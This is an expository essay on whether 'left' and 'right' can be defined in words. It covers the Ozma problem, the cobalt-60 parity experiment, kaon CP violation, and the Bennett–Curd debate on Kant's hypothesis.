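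How much Newman's theorem proves depends on how many words the description leaves open. Some versions of Russell's view express a theory by its Ramsey sentence, which replaces the theoretical words with "there are some properties and relations such that" and keeps the others. Van Fraassen explains that this sentence has all the consequences of the original theory that can be stated in the words it keeps. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) therefore warns against saying that a Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, every word except the logical ones is open, and we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are. The second reading is closer to the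 learner's situation, although she also knows what the relations are.

Hilary Putnam applied a similar argument to language as a whole in 1976. He starts with a theory that passes every test we could set, and a mathematical model in which all its sentences are true. If the model has as many members as the world has things, we can pair them one to one in any way we like. We can then let each word in the theory refer to the things paired with what it refers to in the model. This makes every sentence in the theory true of the world, and Putnam asks how such a theory could be false.

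Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, finds Putnam's conclusion incredible and the mathematics behind it trivial. Putnam needs only the fact that a theory true in one structure is also true in any structure that matches it relation for relation. This is the general form of the symmetry theorem, so the argument about mirror images rests on the same mathematics. But Putnam lets the word "distance" change its meaning to suit each pairing, so every pairing works, whereas the learner keeps the word's ordinary meaning, which allows only shifts, rotations and reflections.

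Lewis imagines a detective who introduces "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. If two people fit the description perfectly, the name refers equally to both. Lewis calls this milder problem moderate indeterminacy and thinks nobody should deny that it happens. He adds that the detective might introduce two names together, "Jack" and "Jill", for a couple who did different things. Introducing "left" and "right" only as the two opposite directions at right angles to up and front is like introducing "Jack" and "Jill" for two people who did all the same things.

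### Could natural properties break the tie?

Lewis answers Putnam by adding a requirement on what words refer to. Some classes are more natural than others, meaning that their members really are alike. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give Lewis's example that being negatively charged is far more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language best balances making what people say true with giving their words natural referents. Most of Putnam's pairings fail because they give words absurd referents.

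This does help the learner with grouping. She might wonder whether "left" applies to left gloves made before 1950 and right gloves made since. If she and the speaker have discussed only gloves made before 1950, nothing he has said rules this out, but that class is much less natural than the class of all left gloves or the class of all right gloves.

It doesn't help her with labelling. Lewis thinks the most natural properties are the fundamental physical ones, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. If the fundamental properties are unchanged by reflection, neither kind of glove is more natural than the other. For any definition of one kind that starts from a sample glove, there is an equally long definition of the other kind that starts from that glove's mirror image.

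Even if one kind of handedness were more natural than the other, that alone would not tell a learner which word refers to which kind. Lewis tells us to make the referents as natural as possible overall, and the learner has two words to interpret. If she swaps "left" and "right", the words still refer to the same two classes, so their total naturalness is the same. Naturalness could break the tie only if something she had been told connected one of the words, and not the other, with the more natural kind. Laws of physics that treat mirror images differently needn't show that one kind is more natural, because, as Baker (2010) argues, such laws are compatible with the view that handedness is a relation between things.

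Lewis was also answering a different question from hers, namely what makes a word refer to one thing and not another, whether or not the person using it can tell. Many philosophers think the answer is a causal chain, such as the one that leads from the learner back through the speaker to the adult who once tapped his left hand. If they are right, "left" may already refer to the left side when she says it, and she could know that it does without knowing which of her hands to raise. Van Fraassen makes a related point with the example of Piet, a Dutch speaker learning English. When Piet asks in Dutch whether "cat" is the word for *katten*, he is asking about something he doesn't know. Translated into English, his question becomes whether "cat" is the word for cats, and no English speaker could coherently answer no.

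## Explaining left and right to a distant stranger by radio

The symmetry theorem applies only if reflection preserves everything the speaker can mention, including the laws of nature. Before 1957 almost every physicist thought those laws were the same for mirror images. In 1964 the mathematics writer Martin Gardner posed the puzzle of how to explain left and right to people on another planet. He called it the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, a search for radio signals from other stars (TIME's *Science*, 1960). In *The Ozma Problem and the Fall of Parity*, Gardner (1991) recalls that astronomers in his college days thought planets were extremely rare, but had since come to suspect that our galaxy holds billions of them.

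### The rules and the reasons for them

A speaker on Earth exchanges coded pulses with a stranger who has a good laboratory. He may send her any message and ask her to perform any experiment. But they must not both be able to observe any handed object, near or far, and he must not use the radio wave's polarisation, which is the way its electric field points or turns. He succeeds if she uses "left" for the side he calls left.

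The speaker may send any message, so that a failure can't be blamed on the stranger's vocabulary. In his Cornell lecture *Symmetry in Physical Law*, Feynman uses an idea from the physicist Philip Morrison to explain how the two could build a language from nothing. The speaker sends one tick and the word for one, then two ticks and the word for two. Later he sends a list of numbers with a name beside each, and she notices that the numbers have the same proportions as the weights of the atoms. He can even tell her that he is six feet tall by giving his height as about 17 billion hydrogen atoms.

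The stranger is allowed to do experiments because otherwise she would be like the learner in the closed room, who has a true description of the world outside but no way to compare it with her own hands.

The ban on common objects excludes some proposals that would work. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge Part III* collects several from readers. One is to draw lines from the centre of our galaxy to three other galaxies, chosen so that the four points don't lie in one plane. Four such points are enough to fix a handedness, as with the ink spots on the hand. Pulsars, stars that send out regular radio pulses, would also work. But galaxies or pulsars that both parties can observe are a shared sample, and nobody doubts that left and right can be explained with one.

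The rule about polarisation has the same purpose. In a circularly polarised wave, the electric field turns as the wave travels, like the thread of a corkscrew. The speaker could transmit a right-handed wave with the message "this is right-handed", and the stranger could detect the direction of the twist with two antenna rods set at right angles, one a quarter of a wavelength behind the other. He would then have sent her an example of right-handedness instead of a description. Under the rules she may use only the pattern of pulses, which has an order in time but no handedness.

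### Proposals that fail

The speaker might try to send a picture. Suppose he sends fifteen pulses, some long (■) and some short (□), and tells the stranger to arrange them in five rows of three, starting with the top row. She knows which way is up, but she also has to fill each row from one side or the other.

| Rows filled from our left | Rows filled from our right |
|---|---|
| ■ □ □ | □ □ ■ |
| ■ □ □ | □ □ ■ |
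| ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ |
| ■ □ ■ | ■ □ ■ |
| ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ ■ |

She gets a b in one case and a d in the other. To get the correct letter, she would need the instruction "start each row at the left". A three-dimensional blueprint fails too, as the coordinates did with the figure of rods. Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* imagines that aliens send us the plans of a spaceship that will disintegrate unless it flies in a right-handed spiral.

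The speaker in Feynman's lecture can't use the heart to explain left and right to the Martian, because the speaker is trying to tell the Martian which side the heart goes on.

Feynman then tries to define right using sugar. When polarised light passes through a solution of beet sugar, its polarisation turns to the right, whichever end of the tank the light enters. This doesn't show that a law of nature prefers one side, because the turning depends on which of two mirror-image molecules the sugar contains. Sugar that chemists make from simple gases contains equal numbers of both and doesn't turn the light. If bacteria feed on it, they eat only the kind that beets make, and the remaining sugar turns the light to the left. Living things on Earth use one kind of molecule, probably because an early ancestor happened to. Life elsewhere could have started with the other, so the stranger's sugar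 might turn the light to the left.

A planet's rotation seems more promising, since every planet turns, but it helps only if the stranger knows which pole is north. On Earth, the sun rises on your right when you face north. The stranger can find her planet's two poles and see where her sun rises, but the rules don't allow the speaker to use the Pole Star to tell her which pole is north. The speaker could define north as the pole from above which a planet appears to turn anticlockwise, but the stranger doesn't know which way is anticlockwise.

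Magnets have misled more people, because textbooks explain them with a hand. If you curl the fingers of your right hand around a coil of wire in the direction of the current, your thumb points to the coil's north pole. The stranger can't follow this rule because she doesn't know which hand is her right. If she used her left, she would swap the names of the poles but never discover her mistake. To predict which way a magnet pushes a wire, she would have to use the same hand again, and the two errors would cancel. Feynman (1957) makes this point about Alice, who would find that her rules worked behind the looking glass.

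A compass needle beside a wire is a harder case. *pierre puzzle* describes a needle that lies in the same plane as an electrical circuit, so that the apparatus looks the same on both sides of the plane. Yet when someone closes the switch, the needle's north end always turns out of the plane to the same side. *pierre answer* explains that the arrangement was never symmetrical. The needle is magnetic because many of its electrons spin the same way round, and a mirror would reverse their spin. So the speaker would have to tell the stranger which end of her needle to paint as the north end, and he can't do that without telling her which way the electrons spin.

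All these attempts fail because the stranger could follow the speaker's instructions correctly in either of two mirror-image ways, and she would report both results in the same words. Feynman imagines a clock and a second clock with every part reversed, even the threads of the screws. If the laws of nature are the same for mirror images, the two clocks will always agree, and so will the results from two mirror-image laboratories. Before 1957, as far as anyone knew, no experiment the stranger could do would tell her which side the speaker called left.

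### The question Lee and Yang asked

The first doubts about mirror symmetry came from two unstable particles. They had the same lifetime and, as far as anyone could measure, the same mass, but one decayed into two pions and the other into three. The similarities suggested a single particle, but in quantum mechanics mirror symmetry implies conservation of parity, which forbids one particle from decaying in both ways. Feynman reports that Martin Block, an experimenter, suggested at a conference in April 1956 that there was only one particle and that the conservation law was wrong.

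In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), Lee and Yang reviewed the evidence for the law. The evidence was good for electromagnetism and for the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but they found none for the weak force, which causes the kind of radioactivity called beta decay. The many experiments on beta decay had measured only quantities such as energies and the angles between the paths of particles. These are parity-even, in Lester's term, so even a strong preference for one hand would not have shown up in them. The American Physical Society's history *October 1956* (2022) adds that some experiments in the 1930s had in fact revealed the preference, but everyone missed it.

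Lee and Yang proposed measuring a parity-odd quantity. A spinning nucleus has an axis, which by convention points towards the side from which the nucleus appears to turn anticlockwise. Let θ be the angle between this direction and the path of an electron that leaves the nucleus. Lee and Yang showed that the number of electrons at each angle should be proportional to 1 + α cos θ, where α must be found by experiment. If the law of parity holds, α is zero.

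A spinning top beside an upright mirror shows why. Its image spins the opposite way but stays upright. Now suppose that nuclei spinning anticlockwise, as seen from above, emit most of their electrons downwards. In the mirror, nuclei spinning clockwise emit most of theirs downwards. If nature is mirror-symmetric, real clockwise nuclei must do the same. But if we turn one of these upside down, it spins anticlockwise and emits most of its electrons upwards, which contradicts what we supposed. So if nature is mirror-symmetric, nuclei must emit electrons equally in both directions.

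### The cobalt experiment

Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University carried out the test with a group at the US National Bureau of Standards. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) describes how they grew a layer of radioactive cobalt-60, about two thousandths of an inch thick, on a crystal of another salt. At ordinary temperatures, heat keeps the nuclei pointing in all directions, so the group cooled the crystal to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, according to NIST, the Bureau's successor. They then raised a coil around the crystal, and the coil's magnetic field lined up the nuclei.

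A small crystal two centimetres above the cobalt flashed whenever an electron hit it, and a four-foot plastic rod carried the light out of the refrigerator to a detector. Other counters recorded gamma rays, which showed how well the nuclei were lined up. The group could reverse the magnetic field to make the nuclei spin the other way and see whether the number of electrons going up changed.

More electrons left against the spin of the nucleus than along it. Wu and colleagues estimated α at roughly −0.4 for their imperfectly aligned nuclei, so for every seven electrons that left directly against the spin, about three left directly along it. After about six minutes, the crystal had warmed up, the nuclei had lost their alignment, and the difference had disappeared.

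The group also had to rule out that the magnet was bending the electrons' paths. They dried a drop of cobalt solution on a plastic disc and fixed it to the same housing, so that the magnetic surroundings were the same but the nuclei weren't cold enough to line up. The difference between field up and field down disappeared. A muon decay experiment at Columbia, which Feynman describes alongside Wu's, found a similar preference within days.

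### The instruction to send

Feynman published a message for the stranger the next month. It tells her where to put the heart in a model of a human being. With the steps spelled out, it runs:

1. Stand the model upright. Place very cold cobalt-60 in a magnetic field that runs along the line between the model's head and feet.
2. Count the electrons that the cobalt emits towards the head and towards the feet. If more go towards the feet, reverse the magnet.
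3. Without changing the magnet again, put a wire in the same field and send a current through it, so that the electrons in the wire flow from the face to the back of the head.
4. The field will push the wire to one side. That side is called "left", and the heart goes there.

These steps don't mention a magnetic pole, a clock or a hand. The stranger can wind her coil and connect the battery either way, because step 2 corrects for her choice. She knows up from down and the face from the back of the head, so she needs only one more yes-or-no answer to tell left from right. She gets that answer, which no description could give her, when the wire moves.

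In the 1964 lecture Feynman gives a shorter version that uses the electron's own spin. An electron from beta decay spins to the left as seen from behind. If it travels upwards through a body, the side of the electron that moves from back to front is on the body's left.

### Would a simpler test do?

Wu's experiment needs a refrigerator that few laboratories can reproduce. Elitzur and Shinitzky, in *P-Violation Manifested at the Molecular Level*, propose that the stranger use chemistry at room temperature instead. The weak force gives mirror-image molecules slightly different energies. For amino acids, the difference is 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶ times the energy of ordinary thermal motion.

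Elitzur and Shinitzky agree that nobody could detect this directly. They estimate that making a mole of an amino acid, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, would yield an excess of ten thousand to a hundred thousand molecules of the more stable form. Their energy figures seem to allow for millions, but even that is far smaller than the excess chance alone would typically produce. That would be around 8 × 10¹¹ molecules of one form or the other, the square root of the total number.

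So they rely on amplification. They attach a fatty tail to each form of the amino acid serine, which makes the molecules clump together in water. The two solutions rotate polarised light in opposite directions, and in an earlier experiment by Shinitzky the amounts of rotation differed by up to 50 per cent. If the same form always had the stronger effect, the stranger could shine light through one solution and then the other, and identify the direction of the leftover rotation as left or right.

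The difficulty is that getting from the energy difference to a 50 per cent effect takes an amplification of about 10¹⁶. A trace of some other handed substance in one of the samples would also make the two rotations unequal, and such substances are everywhere on Earth because living things make them. If that is the cause, a stranger whose planet has life of the opposite handedness might get the opposite result, so chemists would have to rule out contamination before anyone sent the instruction. If the effect is real, it comes from the same weak force as the effect in Wu's experiment, so it would be a more convenient way of sending the same answer.

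### A stranger made of antimatter

Feynman noticed in 1957 that the cobalt message might go wrong. Every kind of particle has an antiparticle with the same mass and the opposite electric charge. The electron's antiparticle is the positron, and atoms of antimatter would have positrons where ours have electrons. As far as physicists could then tell, an apparatus made of antimatter would behave like the mirror image of the same apparatus made of ordinary matter.

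Suppose the stranger and her laboratory are made of antimatter. She follows the message, taking "electron" to mean the light particle in the outer part of an atom, which for her is a positron. Her anti-cobalt emits positrons against the magnetic field, just as our cobalt emits electrons against it, so the first two steps give the same field. But the field pushes moving positrons the other way, so her wire moves to the right, and she puts the heart there.

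Asking the stranger whether her electrons are negative wouldn't reveal whether she is made of antimatter, because "negative" is only our name for the charge that electrons have. Her atoms would weigh the same as ours, so she would have learned the names of the elements without any trouble. Feynman later told this as a story in which the two people meet in space, having agreed to shake right hands. He advised against touching the stranger's hand if she holds out her left, because matter and antimatter annihilate each other.

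In 1957 Feynman saw no way for the speaker to find out in advance. He was relying on CP (charge and parity) symmetry, which combines a mirror reflection with an exchange of matter and antimatter. From 1964 onwards, experiments with kaons showed that this symmetry isn't exact either.

### Counting kaon decays

A neutral kaon is an unstable particle about half as heavy as a proton. It has a short-lived and a long-lived form, and a physicist can isolate the long-lived kaons by waiting for the others to decay. About two in five of the long-lived kaons decay into a pion, a neutrino and either an electron or a positron. If *CP* symmetry held exactly, these decays would produce equal numbers of electrons and positrons, but they produce slightly more positrons.

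Physicists express the size of the difference by subtracting the rate of electron decays from the rate of positron decays and dividing by the sum. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab used 298 million decays to measure this as (3.322 ± 0.058 ± 0.047) × 10⁻³, where the first uncertainty is statistical and the second comes from the apparatus (*A Measurement of the KL Charge Asymmetry*). *New Results on Kaon Decays from NA48* reports a preliminary figure from a separate experiment that agrees very well, and *Measurement of the charge asymmetry for the K_S → πeν decay* (2018) still gives KTeV's value as the most precise.

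A million decays of this kind will produce about 501,700 positrons and 498,300 electrons. Chance alone would usually make the two numbers differ by around a thousand, so a difference of more than three thousand is already good evidence that positrons are produced more often. With ten million decays, the stranger could be practically certain.

The speaker can now add a question to his message: "Is the more common light particle the same as the ones in your atoms, or the opposite?" She can find out without knowing which way is left, by sending both through the same magnetic field and seeing whether they bend the same way or opposite ways. Long-lived kaons decay in the same proportions whatever the laboratory is made of, so her answer depends only on her atoms. If it is "the opposite", she is made of matter like ours and the cobalt instruction is correct as it stands. If it is "the same", she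 is made of antimatter, and the speaker tells her to put the heart on the other side.

### Reversing time as well

One symmetry, called CPT, has no known violation. According to the CPT theorem, in any theory of the kind physicists use for particles, the laws stay the same if one simultaneously exchanges matter with antimatter, reflects everything in a mirror and reverses the direction of time. Physicists continue to test this, for example by comparing the asymmetry of long-lived kaons with that of short-lived ones. The two asymmetries should be equal if the theorem holds.

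One can imagine a stranger for whom all three are reversed. Each of her experiments, including the kaon count, would give the result the speaker predicts, and she would put the heart on the wrong side without either of them suspecting it. But they couldn't have had the conversation, because she would receive his message last pulse first, and she would think that what he takes for her reply was arriving from him. So a stranger who can answer a question after hearing it has the same direction of time as the speaker.

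The rules of the Ozma problem therefore do allow one sample, the order of the pulses. The speaker and the stranger both observe it, which gives them a common before and after. They still need the experiments to establish a common left and right.

### What the speaker and the stranger share

The cobalt message works for the same sort of reason that "the side where the heart is" works between two people on the telephone. The learner examines something near her that the speaker has never seen, but the speaker has reason to think it is the same way round as the one near him. For hearts, the reason is common ancestry, and for cobalt it is that the laws of nature are the same everywhere.

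He could be wrong about that. Lee and Yang wondered whether every particle might have a partner of the opposite handedness, with both left-handed and right-handed protons, for example, which would make nature as a whole symmetrical. Protons on Earth would then nearly all be of one kind. A stranger made of the other kind would see her cobalt do the opposite of ours, and she couldn't detect the difference from the kaon count, because a reflection doesn't change the number of positrons. Physicists have found no such particles, but the message works only if there are none where she lives.

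The explanation also depends on her doing the experiment. Suppose she has no cobalt and the speaker sends her Wu's paper instead. She reads that electrons prefer the direction opposite to the nuclear spin, but physicists define the direction of spin using the word "anticlockwise" or a right hand. She could learn the whole theory of the weak force and calculate α correctly, and still not know which of her hands is the left one. To find out, she has to watch which way the wire moves. Philosophers disagree about whether the speaker has then told her what "left" means or got her to show it to herself.

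## Bennett's thesis that left and right must be shown

In *The difference between right and left* (1970), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that Kant was probably the first to notice something peculiar about this difference, but failed to say exactly what it was. Bennett thought Kant came closest in his 1770 dissertation. In the translation Bennett quotes, Kant says that two matching hands are interchangeable in every respect one can state "in terms intelligible to the mind through a verbal description", yet they can't fill the same space.

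Kant's point was about concepts and intuition, while Bennett's thesis is about the more ordinary matter of how one person can explain a word to another. Someone who rejects all of Kant's views about space can still ask whether Bennett's thesis is true.

### The Kantian Hypothesis

Bennett claims to find in Kant a thesis about the meanings of "right" and "left", and calls it the Kantian Hypothesis. Curd takes no position on whether Kant really held it. One can state it like this:

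Nobody can explain what "left" and "right" mean by general description alone. At some point the person explaining has to show the learner an example.

This wording is reconstructed from the passage Bennett quotes, Curd's report that the thesis is about meanings, and the contrast between showing and telling in the title of Curd's paper. General terms, such as "hand", "magnet" and "longer than", could apply to any number of things, unlike "Greenwich" and "this glove".

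The argument for the hypothesis is also a reconstruction, from the same materials and the symmetry theorem, so its steps are not Bennett's own:

1. Someone has explained "left" to a learner only if she can then tell which of two opposite sides it applies to.
2. An explanation by description uses only general terms.
3. None of those terms may depend on left and right for its own explanation.
4. Whatever such a description says about the left side of things the learner can examine is equally true of the right side.
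5. So the description doesn't enable her to tell which side is left.
6. If describing fails, the only other way to explain a word is to show an example.
7. So somebody has to show her an example.

The first premise is open to dispute. If the learner on the telephone has the meaning of the word as soon as she can ask which hand is her left, the hypothesis is false regardless of the physics, because nobody has shown her anything. A defender could reply that she borrows the meaning from other people who were once shown an example. The hypothesis would then be about how the word entered the language.

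The third premise excludes words like "clockwise", "east" and "starboard", which are easy to use by accident. Without it, the hypothesis would be trivially false, since anyone can explain "left" to someone who understands "clockwise".

The fourth premise needs its clause about what the learner can examine. "The side most people write with" is a general description that is true of the right and false of the left, but it did not help the learner in the closed room. Even with that clause, the premise follows from geometry only if nothing else she can examine distinguishes left from right, so it depends on the laws of physics.

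The argument that left and right must be shown because description fails assumes that describing and showing are the only ways to explain a word. But people also explain words by giving instructions, such as how to make something or carry out a test. Bennett and Curd disagree mainly about whether instructions count as telling or showing.

### What might be peculiar about the pair

In *Handedness, Self-Models and Embodied Cognitive Content*, Lyre (2007) uses dice to show how left and right differ from other choices that a description leaves open. A speaker asks a stranger on another planet to number the faces of a cube so that opposite faces add up to seven. The stranger can put the 1 on any face, and the 6 goes opposite. She can then put the 2 on any of the remaining four faces, with the 5 opposite. Neither choice matters, because if she had chosen differently she could turn the cube until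 it looked the same.

That leaves two faces for the 3, and this choice does matter. On one die, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 run clockwise around the corner where they meet, and on the other they run anticlockwise. There are 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 ways to number the cube, but a cube can sit in 24 positions, so these make only two different dice. If the speaker and the stranger meet, there is an even chance that their dice will match.

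Lyre distinguishes handedness as such from "which-is-which" handedness, much as sorting things into two groups differs from labelling the groups. The Kantian Hypothesis is plausible only as a claim about labelling.

The labels "left" and "right" are conventions, as all words are. Nobody could work out from the anatomy of cats that English speakers call them "cats", but the speaker can describe the animal, with its whiskers and retractable claws, and say "we call those cats". Until 1957 he could not do the same for "left", because every description he could give of one side, in terms the stranger could use, fitted the other side equally well.

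### Bennett and Curd on the cobalt message

Bennett suggests that messages about parity violation refute the hypothesis. The cobalt message mentions cobalt, electrons, a magnet, a wire, a head and a face in general terms, with no proper names and no terms that depend on left and right. Yet a stranger who follows its instructions ends up calling the correct side "left". The premise that every usable description fits both sides is false, because wires and cobalt behave in a way that distinguishes the two sides.

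Curd replies that the hypothesis, properly understood, survives. According to Lyre, Curd calls what happens in such cases "ostension at a distance". The stranger still has to look at something handed, the outcome of her experiment. Her outcome and the one the speaker looked at are what philosophers call different tokens of one type, like two copies of a newspaper.

An ordinary case makes Curd's point more persuasive. A decorator wants to explain on the telephone which colour he calls "teal", so he tells his customer to go to a certain chain of shops, buy tin number 412 and open it. Once she has done so, she knows which colour he means. He has used only words, but few people would say that he had put the colour into words, because he told her how to get a sample and she learned the colour by looking at it. The cobalt message would work in the same way, except that the laws of nature, rather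 than a chain of shops, would ensure that every laboratory could get the same sample.

### Told, or shown by nature?

The stranger can't raise the correct hand until she has watched the wire, so one might conclude that what she sees, rather than the message, explains the word.

But that standard is too strict. Suppose a chemistry teacher says that an acid is a substance that turns blue litmus paper red. A pupil can fully understand this and still need to dip the paper to find out whether a liquid is an acid. Nobody would conclude that the teacher had failed to explain "acid" in words, or that the litmus paper was an example of an acid. The teacher gave an operational definition, which explains a word by a procedure and its result. Lyre applies the same term to parity experiments.

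The same message would let the learner use cobalt in two ways. She could use it as the pupil uses litmus, testing every glove and never keeping a sample for comparison. Each time, she stands the glove beside the apparatus with the fingers up and the palm facing the way the model's face points. If the wire moves away from the thumb, it is a left glove. Alternatively, she could do the experiment once, mark one of her own gloves "left", and compare all the others with it. Then it does look as though nature has supplied a sample.

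Suppose the stranger did the experiment years ago and remembers which way the wire moved. When the speaker's message arrives, she raises the correct hand without repeating the experiment. It would be odd to say that anyone had shown her anything. She already knew something true of only one of her two sides, and the speaker told her what that side is called. Curd could answer that she is relying on a remembered sample. But she also relies on remembered samples to understand "stone" or "falls", so by that standard people hardly ever explain anything in words alone.

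The strongest consideration on Curd's side is that the cobalt experiment can give the wrong answer, whereas the people who first called one side of their bodies "left" could hardly have been wrong about which side the word named. If the stranger is made of antimatter, the uncorrected message leads her to the wrong side, and the speaker would say that she had mislabelled it. So the speaker's community set the standard for what counts as left when they named a side of their own bodies, and the wire only gives the stranger evidence about which of her sides matches theirs. Similarly, a factory can fill the tin of paint with the wrong colour, and the customer will then be mistaken about teal.

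### A word made up in advance

A word for the left side could be introduced by a description instead of by pointing to a hand. Suppose that in 1956, before anyone had done the cobalt experiment, two laboratories on different planets agreed by radio that "blick" would mean the side to which the wire moves when someone follows the instructions in the cobalt message. They knew that there might be no such side, since the wire might move either way at random. If there was one, "blick" referred to it from the start, as "Jack the Ripper" referred to the murderer before the police had a suspect.

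Both laboratories then do the experiment and find out which side is blick. If both are made of ordinary matter, they will agree, and the people on Earth will notice that blick is the side they call left. Neither group has had to show the other anything. The hypothesis is therefore false if it means that a word for that side cannot enter a language by getting its reference from a general description.

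But "blick" doesn't mean the same as "left". A physicist in 1956 could have understood both words completely and still needed to do the cobalt experiment to find out whether blick was left or right. So "the left is the side to which the wire moves" reports a discovery about the left, not the meaning of the word. If the Kantian Hypothesis is about the meaning of "left" in English, the cobalt message doesn't refute it, because the message doesn't state that meaning. This supports Curd's conclusion without relying on the idea of ostension at a distance.

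But it doesn't establish that the meaning has to be shown. The learner on the telephone may already have known the meaning, and the physicist didn't need to see anyone's hand to wonder about blick.

### Seconds and kilograms

If people adopted the cobalt message as a definition of "left", they would no longer need to show a stranger what the word means, and some units of measurement have already changed in this way. For a long time, a second was 1/86,400 of a day, which is useless to a stranger who can't observe the Earth turning. Since 1967, the international definition has been 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium-133 atoms, which a speaker can explain by radio. Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, and anyone who wanted an accurate kilogram had to compare it with that cylinder, usually through a chain of copies. Scientists now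 define it by constants of nature.

If the stranger has never measured the caesium radiation or anything related to it, she can read the caesium definition without knowing whether a second is as long as a blink or a night's sleep. To find out, she has to build the clock. So if needing to observe something makes the cobalt message a kind of showing, the caesium definition is a kind of showing too, even though most people would say it explains in words what a second is.

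The two cases are also mathematically alike. The speaker might tell the stranger that a minute is sixty seconds and a day is 1,440 minutes. These ratios would still hold if she took every unit to be twice as long as he does, just as all the distances in a hand remain the same in its mirror image. The speaker can use caesium to specify a second because its atoms have a rate of their own. If the laws of nature worked equally well at every speed, no description could specify a second, and someone would have to give the stranger a sample.

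In 1955, physicists knew of many processes with a fixed size or rate, since every atom provides some, but of none that preferred one hand. They could define a unit of length or time by describing a physical process, but it seemed that they could not define "left" this way. Two years later, they had found a process that made this possible. A second is still more convenient to define than "left", but only because of the laboratory equipment required.

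The units differ from "left" because people have decided to define them by physical phenomena. In 1960, one could sensibly ask whether a given number of caesium periods was exactly a second, and physicists had measured this. Since 1967, the answer has been true by definition. Nobody has made the same decision about "left" and cobalt. If experimenters announced that everyone had misread the apparatus, people would correct the physics textbooks but not the labels on their gloves. A standards committee could change this by adopting the cobalt message as the official definition of "left". The message would then state the word's meaning, at least as the committee used it, although nothing about cobalt would have changed.

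### Colours

Colours look like a better comparison for someone who thinks that left must be shown. A speaker can teach a learner who has never seen yellow what it looks like by telling her to look at light with a wavelength of 580 nanometres. She needs to see this sample because a wavelength isn't a good definition of yellow. A television, for example, makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and the picture may contain hardly any light of 580 nanometres. She will recognise yellow on the screen by comparing it with the sample, which she couldn't do by checking for that wavelength.

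Showing someone yellow is the clearest case of ostension at a distance, but teaching "left" isn't much like it. A learner who sees yellow for the first time has a new experience, whereas the learner who watches the wire has seen both sides of her room all her life and only finds out which one is called "left". The philosopher Geoffrey Lee notes that left and right are spatial relations, not sensory qualities. The reasons for doubting that words can convey how yellow looks don't apply to "left", because she lacks only the answer to a yes-or-no question, which words can normally convey.

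Both people have to understand the question in the same way. "Is it the side by the window?" would work if the speaker could see her window. The cobalt experiment gives them a question they both understand the same way: "Is it the side the wire moves to?"

### "This side"

An adult might teach a child which side is left by tapping the child's left hand and saying "left is this side". Words like "this" and "that" are demonstratives, and what they refer to depends on the occasion. Here, the tap shows which side "this" refers to. If the adult wrote the same sentence in a letter, the child could not tell from it which side is left.

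The cobalt message says that the field pushes the wire to one side and that people call "that side" left. The phrase "that side" refers back to an earlier phrase and doesn't point at anything, though it looks like a demonstrative too. The speaker could replace it with "the side to which the wire moves", and the message would work just as well in every laboratory.

The learner does need to use a word like "this" in her own thinking. When the wire moves, she has to think "so it's this side", which turns a general description into a fact about her own room. No message could take that step for her, because the speaker knows nothing about the room. But she took the same step when she dropped a pencil to find out which way was down. If needing to think "this" proved that somebody must show her what a word means, it would prove the same of "down", which nobody finds mysterious.

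Lyre gives demonstrative thinking a larger role. He argues that "left" and "right" are indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. He says philosophers mostly agree that descriptions can't replace indexicals, but that a strong proof is hard to find. He thinks the Ozma problem provides such a proof for "left" and "right", which makes them a "proven indexical", perhaps the only one.

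This conclusion doesn't follow. A word can be impossible to explain by description alone without being indexical. No description distinguished Ann from Carol on the bench, but "Ann" names the same woman whoever says it. "Left glove" is like "Ann" in this respect. Two people facing each other across a table will mean different hands by "my hand", but they will agree about which gloves on the table are left gloves. They may disagree about which glove is on the left of the table, but that is because they have chosen different frames of reference.

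Lyre also argues that parity violation makes no difference to his claim, because it is a contingent fact that some particle decays favour one hand, and people would know left from right by their own asymmetrical bodies even if none did. He is right that people knew left from right before 1957, so knowing it can't consist in knowing about cobalt. But Bennett and Curd disagree about whether a speaker can explain the words to someone else, and the speaker may do that with a fact he didn't need in order to learn them. People recognised water long before they knew its chemical formula, yet a speaker can use the formula to tell a chemist on another planet which liquid he means.

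The meaning of "left hand" doesn't depend on any particular hand, so the phrase doesn't contain a hidden demonstrative like the one in "a hand that matches this one". Children learn "left" from different hands and end up with the same word, which keeps its meaning after every teacher has died. Any left hand will do as a sample. The old kilogram, by contrast, was defined by a particular cylinder kept near Paris, and if that cylinder had been lost, people would have had to choose a new standard.

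### When each of them is right

Bennett and Curd can agree about everything that happens in the stranger's laboratory. They disagree about whether it counts as an explanation in words, which can be judged by at least three different standards. The same standards apply to the definition of the second as a unit of time.

| Standard for explaining a word in words | "Left", by cobalt | "A second", by caesium |
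|---|---|---|
| The learner can apply the word without ever observing the process in the recipe or anything that would reveal its result | No | No |
| The learner can apply the word after following instructions in general terms, with no shared sample | Yes | Yes |
| The instructions state what the word means in the speaker's language | No | Yes, since 1967 |

If "in words" restricts what the speaker may send, Bennett is right that the cobalt message refutes the hypothesis. This reading is the natural one for the Ozma problem, where the stranger is free to experiment. It also fits how people ordinarily talk about recipes and definitions.

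Curd is right that the hypothesis survives if "in words" also restricts what the learner may use, so that observing the outcome of an experiment counts as being shown an example. He is also right if an explanation must state the public meaning of "left". On this second reading, though, it is doubtful that showing is necessary, because the learner who asked about her hands may have known the public meaning before anyone showed her anything.

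Bennett began from the thought that left and right are peculiar in some way that Kant hadn't managed to identify. But if observing the outcome of the cobalt experiment counts as being shown what "left" means, then observing caesium counts as being shown what "a second" means, and Bennett's hypothesis no longer sets left and right apart. The remaining peculiarity is physical. Of the forces that physicists have tested, only the weak force distinguishes between mirror images, so the speaker has to rely on it to explain left and right by description. If it didn't distinguish between them, he could still explain seconds and kilograms to the stranger by radio, but to explain left and right he would have to send her an object such as a glove.

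## How bodies and languages tell left from right

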